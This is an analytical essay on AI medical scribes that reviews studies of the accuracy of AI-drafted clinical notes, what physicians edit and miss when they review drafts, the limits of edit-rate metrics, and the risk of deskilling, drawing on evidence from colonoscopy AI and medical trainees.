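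Bainbridge's premise was that the machine does the job better than the person who checks it. Reddy and colleagues compared notes written by AI scribes and clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration. They recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters, six for each case, scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each note out of 50 on a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which rates ten qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness.

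The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports the largest gap for a patient with back pain, at 43.8 points against 20.3, and smaller gaps for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8). The back pain recording had background noise, so much of that gap may come from mishearing rather than poor writing. But the AI notes also scored lower on all ten qualities when the researchers pooled the cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the largest deficit was in thoroughness, at 1.23 points out of 5.

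On this evidence, physicians who sign drafts are better placed than Bainbridge's operator. They can write a better note than the software, so they have good reason to trust their own judgment when a draft conflicts with it. But weaker drafts need more correction, and a physician who can write a good note may still miss what a draft leaves out.

The clinicians in the study could work from a recording without a patient to look after, an advantage physicians rarely have. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) set up a more realistic comparison in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*. Two Australian GPs conducted four simulated consultations and wrote their own notes on a laptop while four AI scribes listened. The GPs' notes averaged 38 points out of 50, and the scribes' averages ranged from 40 to 45.

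The overall difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.071), and the raters disagreed widely. One gave the GPs' notes an average of 27 points and another 46. In an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, pairs of ratings of 220 emergency notes on the original PDQI-9 barely correlated. Small differences on this scale therefore mean little, but disagreement among raters can hardly explain a gap of 23 points or a deficit in every case.

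In the outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes also scored higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), but the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy. Bainbridge's premise therefore probably holds for some notes that clinicians write while seeing patients, but not for notes they write from a recording.

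Foo and colleagues' raters also marked statements in the GPs' notes as "hallucinations", though many were probably correct. One GP recorded a high body mass index when the conversation mentioned only the patient's weight. A note also listed a liver function test when the GP had said only "let's get some blood tests done". The GP knew which tests to order, but the raters counted anything they could not verify from the consultation as invented. Every study that judges physicians' notes against a recording has this problem, because an unspoken decision can look like an error.

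### Errors in physicians' own notes

Fox and colleagues did not audit any notes by physicians, so their 31.3% does not show whether AI drafts are worse than the notes they replace. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with physicians' notes for the same 97 outpatient visits. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI drafts and 20% of the physicians' notes (P = 0.01). The study came from Suki, the company that makes the scribe, and all the authors disclosed ties to it. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's errors, so the direction of the result is fairly credible.

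The size of the difference is less certain. The physicians, one for each specialty, had not attended the visits. They wrote their notes from recordings and transcripts, which they could replay and reread, but they had not seen the patients. The researchers also left out recordings with very poor sound. Reviewers preferred the AI note to the physician's by 47% to 39%, although the AI note was more likely to contain a hallucination. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and better organized, and a physician who likes a draft for those reasons could easily overestimate its accuracy.

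Physicians also recorded examinations that never happened long before AI scribes did. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient encounters. The residents thought the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. When a note described the examination of a body system in terms the observers could check, they confirmed it only 53.2% of the time. The figure was nearly the same with and without human scribes, and Berdahl and colleagues suspect template text as a cause.

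Most of the unconfirmed examinations had little to do with the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, the observers could not confirm 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat, but only 3 of 55 of the abdomen or genitals. The residents had usually done the relevant examination. An AI scribe can invent the relevant examination, as with the rash on the telephone, and physicians used to skimming template text in the examination section may overlook it.

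Physicians also omit a lot. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared 49 recorded visits to Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not find in the transcript, and only 15 fully covered the medical issues patients had raised. In an earlier study the paper cites, actors secretly recorded 105 visits. The notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or about four omissions and nearly two false findings per visit.

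Weiner and colleagues found that 92% of notes included a psychological or social issue when the clinician brought it up, compared with 45% when the patient did. Physicians may have forgotten the issues left out, thought them unimportant or never noticed them. A scribe could help by recording what they overlooked. But if the scribe leaves out the same issue, the physician is unlikely to notice.

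## What clinicians change and what they miss

An error in a draft does little harm if the physician corrects it before signing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at UC Davis Health in California that collected some evidence on what was wrong with drafts and how much physicians changed them. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians, most of them in family or internal medicine, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes.

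### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

The pilot team asked each physician to rate about 20 drafts from their own visits. In a short survey, physicians reported whether each draft left out something they would have written, contained a hallucination, or showed bias that could lead to unfair treatment. They also reported "accidental inclusions", meaning things people said in the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. They rated the risk of leaving each problem uncorrected from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). The physicians rated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the visit.

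| Problem | Drafts with the problem (of 356) | Rated 4 or 5 for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Hallucinations were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to get one of the two highest ratings. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. A third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

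At a rate of 5.3%, a physician who signs 20 drafts a day would see about one potentially serious error a day. The estimate rests on only 19 drafts, so the true rate could plausibly be about 3% to 8%. The estimate may also be too low, because the physicians rated their own drafts and the count includes only errors they noticed while a survey was prompting them to look. It would exclude, for example, a symptom that the software left out and the physician had also forgotten.

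The scribe's vendor supplied the editing data. It counted the words physicians added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the number of words in the signed note. Technical problems limited the note-by-note figures to 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and signed 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

Suppose that physicians left drafts with serious errors unedited exactly as often as other drafts. The share of notes with both a serious error and no edits would then be

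*5.3% × 14.9% ≈ 0.8%*

or about one note in 127. At 20 notes a day, a physician would sign one roughly every six working days.

That assumption of independence is doubtful. A physician who sees a wrong dose will usually correct it, so drafts with serious errors should go unedited less often than others. Many of the unedited notes may have been correct, since physicians found nothing worth flagging in about two thirds of the drafts they rated. But errors may also be more common when physicians are rushed. In a long visit with several people talking, the software is more likely to make mistakes, and the physician is more likely to be running late.

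The calculation also leaves out notes that the physician edited without fixing the serious error, for example by correcting a misspelled name but missing a wrong dose. The pilot did not compare ratings and edits note by note, so it cannot show how many of the 19 serious errors the physicians corrected.

### What the edits consist of

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, a larger study from UC Irvine, compared drafts with signed notes from 34,726 encounters. Clinicians mostly shortened the drafts. The signed notes contained 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer clinical terms. Clinicians replaced only about 1.2% of the deleted everyday terms with a direct clinical equivalent, such as "osteoarthritis" for "degenerative arthritis". They evidently condensed and reorganized the text far more than they translated it into clinical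 language.

For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians and sorted 713 edits by content, where an edit could belong to several groups. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% were swaps between everyday and clinical words.

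Some of these edits look like corrections. Clinicians changed a past hospitalization to an emergency department visit, and changed drug names, dosing schedules and the side of the body. Other edits added detail, as when a hand surgeon replaced a general description of the examination with measurements for each finger. However, Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits, so they could not tell whether the draft or the signed version was right. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages describe the content of the edits, not how often drafts need editing.

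Clinicians also changed how certain the notes sounded. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, tracked expressions of uncertainty in 62,811 note sections. When clinicians reworded a passage, they added such expressions to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of them from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". About 90% of the sections had no rewording of this kind, but changing one word can matter a great deal. If a draft says that a patient has lupus when the physician only suspected it, the next clinician may treat the diagnosis as settled.

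In a separate study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the UC Irvine group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit. Most were frequent users of the Abridge scribe. The table shows how many clinicians raised each reason, which may differ from how many edits each reason led to.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who raised it (of 30) |
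|---|---|
| Making the note professional and quick to review | 26 |
| Adding precision or detail that the specialty needs | 25 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Correcting facts, transcription and attribution | 17 |

The factual errors could be serious. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which the scribe had recorded when a nurse came into the room.

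But many edits had little to do with errors. One clinician might ask a patient about black stool and want the note to say the patient "denies melena", the medical term for it. A neurosurgeon made sure notes listed the weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve some operations. Another specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it.

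### Why a low edit rate is hard to interpret

Vendors and health systems often use the edit rate to judge drafts because they can calculate it automatically. A low rate can mean that the draft was good, that the physician didn't read it, or that the physician has few preferences about style. A high rate can mean that the draft was full of errors or that a careful physician rearranged a correct one.

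The ear, nose and throat specialists at UC Davis illustrate the second case. They found no problems in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family physicians changed a median of 8.3%, although some of the drafts they rated had serious errors. The specialist samples are small, and the rated drafts may not be the ones with editing data. Even so, the edit rate seems unlikely to measure accuracy here.

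How much a draft is edited depends partly on the physician. At UC Davis, individual physicians changed an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of words, all using the same software. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* sorted 207 UC Irvine clinicians by how much they changed the drafts' vocabulary. Moderate changes were made by 175 clinicians and heavy changes by 28, while four made none in any section. Specialty did not clearly explain the differences. Those four may still have corrected a number or a name, which a count of medical terms would miss, but a health system would most want to look into how they check their drafts.

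Surveys have the same ambiguity, because a clinician who overlooks an error will report that the note needed no edits. In the Hawaii pilot by Harvey and colleagues, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no edits and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, which roughly matches the UC Davis data.

Vendors also define the measure in different ways. Kang and Zhang (2026), who work for the scribe's maker, Knowtex, report in *KnowBench* that clinicians kept 97.99% of the draft text across more than a million signed encounters. This can't be compared directly with the 9.0% of words changed at UC Davis, because Knowtex counts only the draft text that clinicians delete or rewrite, while the UC Davis figure also includes what they add. The table applies both definitions to a 200-word draft.

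| What the physician does | Share of words changed, as in Taylor | Share of draft kept, as in Kang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 words about the examination | 20% | 100% |
| Deletes 50 words of small talk | 33% | 75% |
| Corrects one wrong dose | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Signs without reading and leaves the dose wrong | 0% | 100% |

The last two physicians differ by only half a percentage point on either measure, though one has corrected the dose and the other has not. Cutting small talk changes the figures far more than correcting the dose does.

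Kang and Zhang call the clinician's review the "ground truth" for their measure, but acknowledge that clinicians can sign notes that contain errors. They also acknowledge that some of the text clinicians kept had been carried over from earlier visits, and that clinicians do not always read such text. They did not publish how much of each signed note the clinicians had written themselves or how many drafts were never signed. Without those figures, the 97.99% is weak evidence of the drafts' quality.

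They propose looking at edits and review time together. A physician who keeps nearly all of a draft and spends almost no time on it probably did not read it. This would catch the clearest cases, such as a 400-word note signed two seconds after it was opened. It works less well where the record's log doesn't capture time spent reading without editing, because a careful reader could then look like someone who signed without reading. And a physician who spends a minute reading can still miss an error.

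Taylor suggests a more modest use of the edit rate: watching for changes over time. If a physician who used to edit nine notes out of ten starts editing only half, either the drafts have improved or the physician is checking less. A health system could then compare a few signed notes with recordings of the visits to find out which.

### Fabrications that survived a quick edit

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians edit hospital course summaries written by AI and by other physicians. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. For each of 100 stays at NYU Langone Health in December 2023, the researchers had one summary written by the patient's clinicians and one written by a language model from the patient's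 record.

Ten residents, physicians still in specialist training, edited the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They read each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes per summary to make it complete, concise, coherent and free of fabrications. The average AI summary was 282 words, which takes about 70 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That left less than two minutes for checking and editing. The researchers set this limit to simulate the time pressure of clinical work.

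The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text, measured in characters, and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. They rated the two about equal overall and the AI versions more complete, but they found more fabrications in the AI versions. The physician's version had fewer fabrications in 52 of 200 comparisons, the AI version had fewer in 19, and the other 129 showed no difference. Most of the differences were slight. A hospital that looked only at edit rates would not have known that the AI text, though edited less, ended up with more fabrications.

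Fluent prose is a likelier explanation for this result than the usual one, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These residents did not know which summaries came from a machine, so trust in the software is unlikely to be the main reason. A summary that covers everything in a sensible order gives a hurried reader few reasons to stop, whoever wrote it. If the problem lies partly in how people read polished text, warning physicians not to trust AI may help less than health systems hope.

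This explanation is uncertain because, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, the residents may have recognized the AI's writing. The AI summaries were also much more uniform in length than the physicians', which could have helped the residents identify them.

The other, more serious reason is that the senior physicians judged only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many fabrications each draft contained at the start. For example, if the AI summaries began with 20 fabrications and the physicians' with 10, residents who were equally careful with both and removed half of each would leave 10 and 5. The experiment therefore shows that false statements survive a quick review, but not that the residents checked the AI text less thoroughly.

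The residents were also at a disadvantage because, unlike someone who signs a visit note, they had never met the patients. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the experiment, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that this and the short time with the record may have kept the residents from detecting subtle errors. The AI models are also now out of date. They could take in only a limited amount of text, so the tool summarized earlier summaries and often put events in the wrong order. Newer models do not need this workaround.

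### Errors planted in messages to patients

Researchers can measure missed errors directly if they put known errors into the drafts. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with replies to patients' online messages, in an experiment that Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four drafts contained a significant error:

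- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five flagged the problem in a reply about a child. Afterward, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

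Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians account for at least about three in ten of the misses. Their drafts would count as edited in the UC Davis data, so the estimate of one note in 127 could be much too low.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts had no errors. That may have contributed, but four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is a high rate, and the session was short. Anchoring seems at least as likely an explanation. A physician who reads a sensible reply about stomach viruses starts with that diagnosis in mind and may never ask what else could make a child vomit. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment does not show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis,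 or made the other mistakes, if they had written the replies themselves.

The physicians in the experiment had to judge advice to patients they had never met, with only a message to go on, whereas a physician who signs a visit note was at the visit. The miss rate for visit notes could therefore be well below two thirds, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

The 2016 study of dictated notes offers a rough comparison, using notes that physicians signed in practice. About half of the clinically significant errors that reached the physicians were still in the signed notes.

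### How many serious errors might get through

The number of serious errors in signed notes depends on how often drafts contain one and how often physicians miss it:

*errors in signed notes = errors in drafts × share missed*

The table uses the UC Davis rate of 5.3% for the first number and three different assumptions for the second.

| Share of serious errors missed | Where the assumption comes from | Signed notes with a serious error | In ten days at 20 notes a day |
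|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Unedited notes at UC Davis | 1 in 127 | About 2 |
| 51% | Errors left in dictated notes in 2016 | 1 in 37 | About 5 |
| 67% | Planted errors in patient messages | 1 in 28 | About 7 |

None of these is a measured rate for AI-drafted visit notes. The UC Davis physicians had noticed the 19 serious errors by the time they rated the drafts, so they probably corrected most of them. They might have noticed fewer in ordinary work, without a survey that asks about omissions and hallucinations. "Serious" also means only that an error could cause harm if it stayed in the note, and many such errors would cause none. A pharmacist might question a dose, or the patient might point out they do not have diabetes.

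A better estimate would require the draft, the signed note and a recording of the visit. The UC Irvine researchers had all but the recordings, and Fox and colleagues had all but the signed notes. With all three, researchers could list the errors in each draft and count how many the physician removed. They wouldn't need to plant errors in real patients' notes, but they would still have to decide what counts as an error.

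### Rare errors and the fiftieth note

Speaking to Medical Economics in 2026, Robert Wachter of UCSF asked whether he would be fully attentive to a fiftieth note if the previous 49 had been perfect, and answered, "If I'm human, the answer is no." Bainbridge made the same point about monitoring a reliable system, and it matches the effect of rare signals in vigilance experiments.

But 49 perfect drafts in a row would have been extraordinary at UC Davis, where physicians flagged something in about a third of the drafts they rated. Even a run of 49 drafts without a serious error would have been unusual. If each draft has a 5.3% chance of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of such a run is

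*(1 − 0.053)⁴⁹ ≈ 7%*

If serious errors fell to one draft in 200, the chance would be about 78%. Wachter's example therefore fits future drafts better than those of 2024. It may also fit future drafts better than today's, since Fox and colleagues still found verified errors in nearly a third of drafts in 2026. It already fits the most harmful kinds of error, such as a false allergy, because they are rare.

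Physicians' experience of the drafts also depends on which errors they catch. If a physician notices only a third of the serious errors in drafts with the UC Davis error rate, there is about a 42% chance that they will go through 49 drafts without noticing one. Each missed error makes the software seem more reliable than it is, which gives the physician less reason to check the next draft, and a physician who hardly checks may sincerely report that the drafts are excellent.

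Thorough checking becomes less worthwhile as drafts improve, so inattention is only part of the problem. If a physician spends two minutes verifying each draft, catches every serious error, and one draft in 20 has one, the physician finds one error for every 40 minutes of checking. If one draft in 200 has a serious error, finding each one takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. A busy physician might reasonably decide to spend that time on patients, and being told to be more careful would not change that calculation.

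Subramanian and Rosner recommend long-term studies of how regular use of AI changes clinicians' behavior, including whether they become complacent about review. The pilots described here are too short to show this. The UC Davis pilot lasted two months, and its physicians were volunteers who knew that the project was about errors. Physicians in their third year of using a good AI scribe may check its notes quite differently.

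Less careful checking does not make signed notes worse if the drafts improve enough. Even if physicians stopped checking altogether, signed notes would contain only the errors already in the drafts. If physicians now miss half of the serious errors, halving the number in the drafts would keep signed notes as safe as they are today without any checking. If physicians now miss only a tenth, the drafts would need to contain a tenth as many serious errors.

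## Skill, memory and clinical reasoning when the draft comes first

Bainbridge expected skills to fade once a machine takes over the work that kept them in practice, a loss now called deskilling. A physician who has stopped reading drafts carefully could start again tomorrow, but a lost skill would take longer to regain, and the physician might not notice it was gone. Writing a note involves at least four abilities, and signing drafts exercises some of them much more than others.

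| Ability | What still exercises it when a draft comes first | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Composing a note | Rewriting weak passages, and writing whole notes when the scribe is off | Choosing the facts and putting them in order |
| Remembering the patient | Talking to the patient, and comparing the draft with memory | Going back over the visit to write it down |
| Reasoning through a diagnosis | Questioning, examining and deciding on treatment | Finding gaps in the reasoning while writing it out |
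| Judging whether a draft is right | Every draft the physician reads properly | Nothing directly, but this ability may depend on the others |

Composing is the skill physicians practice least when AI drafts their notes, though the amount of practice varies. Physicians in the UCLA trial still wrote about two thirds of their notes themselves, while some frequent users write hardly any. If composing were the only ability to fade, the harm would be small, because a physician who had become slow at it would just work late on the few days when the software broke down. The loss is more serious if composing also supports memory and reasoning.

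### Writing as a way of thinking

Robert Wachter of UCSF told Medical Economics that typing a note used to remind him, in mid-sentence, of something he had not asked. He thinks writing is probably "more cognitively active than reading over a draft". One of the 17 Toronto family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described the same check. This physician has a set of questions for every patient with a fever and a runny nose, and while typing would sometimes see that the note looked short and work out which group of questions was missing. Most AI scribes produce the draft after the conversation has ended, when the patient may already have left.

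Writing a note can also expose a gap in the examination. A doctor writing that a patient with a painful shoulder has probably torn a tendon may want to add that the arm is weak, and then realize that nobody tested its strength. If a draft already says "probable tendon injury, refer to physiotherapy", the doctor may not notice that the test is missing.

In an essay, Voigt (2026) disputes the assumption that writing a note can be separated from the thinking it records. Brandon Hill, a machine learning scientist at Dartmouth, made a similar point to AAOS Now, an orthopedic surgeons' magazine. He said that clinicians used to reflect on a patient because they had to put the case together themselves, and that now they review a case that software has put together. Voigt and Hill both argue from experience, without measurements.

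Spencer Dorn, a professor of medicine at the University of North Carolina, shares some of this concern but doubts that physicians should be so loyal to the old way of writing notes. In The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?*, he points out that physicians had already handed much of their writing to the electronic record, and that many notes were bloated and illogical before AI. A physician who filled in a template by clicking probably did little thinking in the process. The form of the note has certainly changed many times, though Dorn goes too far when he says that physicians did not write notes until the early 1900s. Chen, Leung and Bajra, in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, trace written case records back to ancient civilizations.

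Physicians with a scribe may also do aloud some of the thinking they would do when writing a note. Some of the Toronto physicians summarized the visit for the scribe before the patient left, and one said that using a scribe had encouraged them to explain the reasons for their recommendations. A spoken summary requires the physician to select and order the facts, much as writing does, and the patient is still there to answer any question the physician forgot to ask. For physicians who do this regularly, the summary could replace the check that typing gave them.

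Current scribes also leave some of the hardest writing to the physician. One Toronto physician told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, then added the more worrying details to the note afterward because saying them aloud would have frightened her. As long as the software cannot make such judgments, physicians have to make them and write them down themselves. A scribe that inferred the likely diagnosis would save more time, but it would also give physicians less practice at making such judgments.

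The argument that writing is part of thinking is therefore most convincing about the lost chance to notice a missing question or test, and less convincing about diagnosis as a whole, because physicians do most of their diagnosing while they talk to and examine the patient.

### Attention during the visit and memory afterward

Medical Economics reports that the Edinburgh review by Lucas Seuren and colleagues includes anecdotes of clinicians who found their own notes unfamiliar or did not remember a returning patient. According to epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), the anecdotes of poorer recall concern clinicians who rely heavily on the software. Only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical studies. The anecdotes show that some clinicians have had this experience, but not how many, or whether they remembered their patients better before using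 the software.

The Toronto interviews are more informative, though they too rely on what physicians said about themselves. Five of the 17 described poorer recall, while ten said that the scribe helped them listen. One physician used to read last month's note and have the whole picture within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's notes. The physician was unsure whether the cause was the notes' layout or not having written them. A better template would solve the problem only if the layout was the cause. Twelve of the 17 had used a scribe for less than six months when the researchers interviewed them in late 2024, so some may not yet have been used to the format.

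A physician who is not typing may take in more during the visit but remember less of it later, because recalling events to write them down helps fix them in memory. More attention to the patient may not mean closer listening, either. Dorn cites an essay in which the emergency physician Helen Ouyang says that someone who no longer has to take notes may put less work into building the patient's story in their own mind. The observers in Singapore measured how long clinicians looked at the patient, but not what the clinicians remembered afterward.

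Whether the physician has the note at hand also matters. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians said the drafts helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have recorded themselves. A physician who has such a note at a follow-up appointment may know the patient better than before, but one who takes a pharmacist's call in the corridor must rely on memory alone.

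Chen and colleagues cite a study of essay writing which suggests that people who write with a language model may remember less of the text and feel less ownership of it. The risk is probably smaller for physicians, because they have spoken to the patient and made the decisions, whereas someone who has a model write an essay may never have thought about its content.

Poorer memory would also make review harder. One Toronto physician described finding a statement in a draft and not knowing whether the patient had said it or the scribe had made it up. Another worried about having to remember until the end of the day which details to add or remove. Physicians who review each draft straight after the visit avoid most of this problem, even if their memory of the patient is worse a month later.

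A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Physicians could see some patients with a scribe and others without, in random order, and answer questions about each patient a week later without opening the record. Until someone reports such results, poorer recall is a plausible effect that a minority of users describe.

### The ability to judge a draft

Wachter is not very worried about deskilling. He finds it hard to imagine losing the ability to read a note and see whether it is accurate. This seems right for physicians like him, who read their own drafts and their colleagues' notes every day. Recognizing a wrong dose ten minutes after prescribing the drug takes memory and attention more than any special skill.

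Noticing an omission takes more knowledge, because the reader needs an idea of what the note should contain. The Toronto physician's set of questions for a fever came from years of practice. Experienced physicians use that knowledge whenever they take a history, so they should retain it even if they never type another note. They may still fail to apply it, and Wachter expects his own attention to slip after a run of perfect drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even after they had AI literacy training. For physicians who learned to write notes by hand, inattention and misplaced trust are probably more immediate threats than a loss of skill.

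### Colonoscopy without the AI

The closest measured case in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether AI was used. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

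| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centers, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different kinds of patients. Budzyń and colleagues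 had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

Detection with the AI on was also below the earlier rate, although that difference was not statistically significant. In 20 randomized trials, similar software had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both later rates. Deskilling could also have lowered both, but only if the AI failed to make up for it.

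The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason for AI to affect women so much more. If the women happened to have an unusually good three months before the software arrived, a return to their normal rate would produce the same drop.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practice the automated part of a task less and redirect their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the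 AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their own study is a source of hypotheses and needs confirmation.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so it does not rule out a moderate loss.

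The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

Little of the Polish colonoscopy study applies to notes. The software in colonoscopy helps with a visual search, and a doctor who searches less carefully gets no sign of what they missed. A physician whose scribe is turned off still has to write the note, and would notice if writing it had become difficult. The study is more relevant to attention than to writing, and it has little relevance to diagnosis because a scribe does not show the physician where to look.

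But its design would suit notes well. Physicians who use scribes still write their own notes for patients who decline recording. Researchers could compare those notes with ones the same physicians wrote before they had a scribe. They would have to match the visits carefully, since patients who decline may have more sensitive problems.

### Trainees

Wachter and his contemporaries wrote notes for years before they had to check AI drafts, just as the first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand. Today's medical students may not get that practice. Chen and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for the failure to develop an ability because a tool took over too early. Trainees also have more to lose than experienced physicians by not writing their own notes, because they are still learning which facts matter and because supervisors read their notes to see how they think.

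In *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (September 2026), Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman said they found no published studies of how scribes affect the early learning of note writing and clinical reasoning. A Yale trial reported in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a study. All 104 first-year students wrote a note on a simulated patient without a scribe. Then 47 volunteers saw an AI note on the same visit and revised their own. Senior students scored the original and revised notes without knowing which was which.

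The revised notes were about as good as the originals. The chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came, changed the most. Full marks required saying how long the symptoms had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that line. After the students saw the AI notes, the number of fully acceptable chief complaints fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Some students apparently made a sound line worse by shortening it to match the AI's. The decline could be due to chance, since the researchers tested ten parts of the note and this result was borderline (P = 0.05).

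The trial provides little evidence about never-skilling, because it lasted for only one note and the students did the work themselves before they saw the AI's version. In clinics, the draft usually comes first. Of the 47 students, 31 thought an AI note would be helpful as a first draft, and 10 thought it might make it harder to learn to write a good one.

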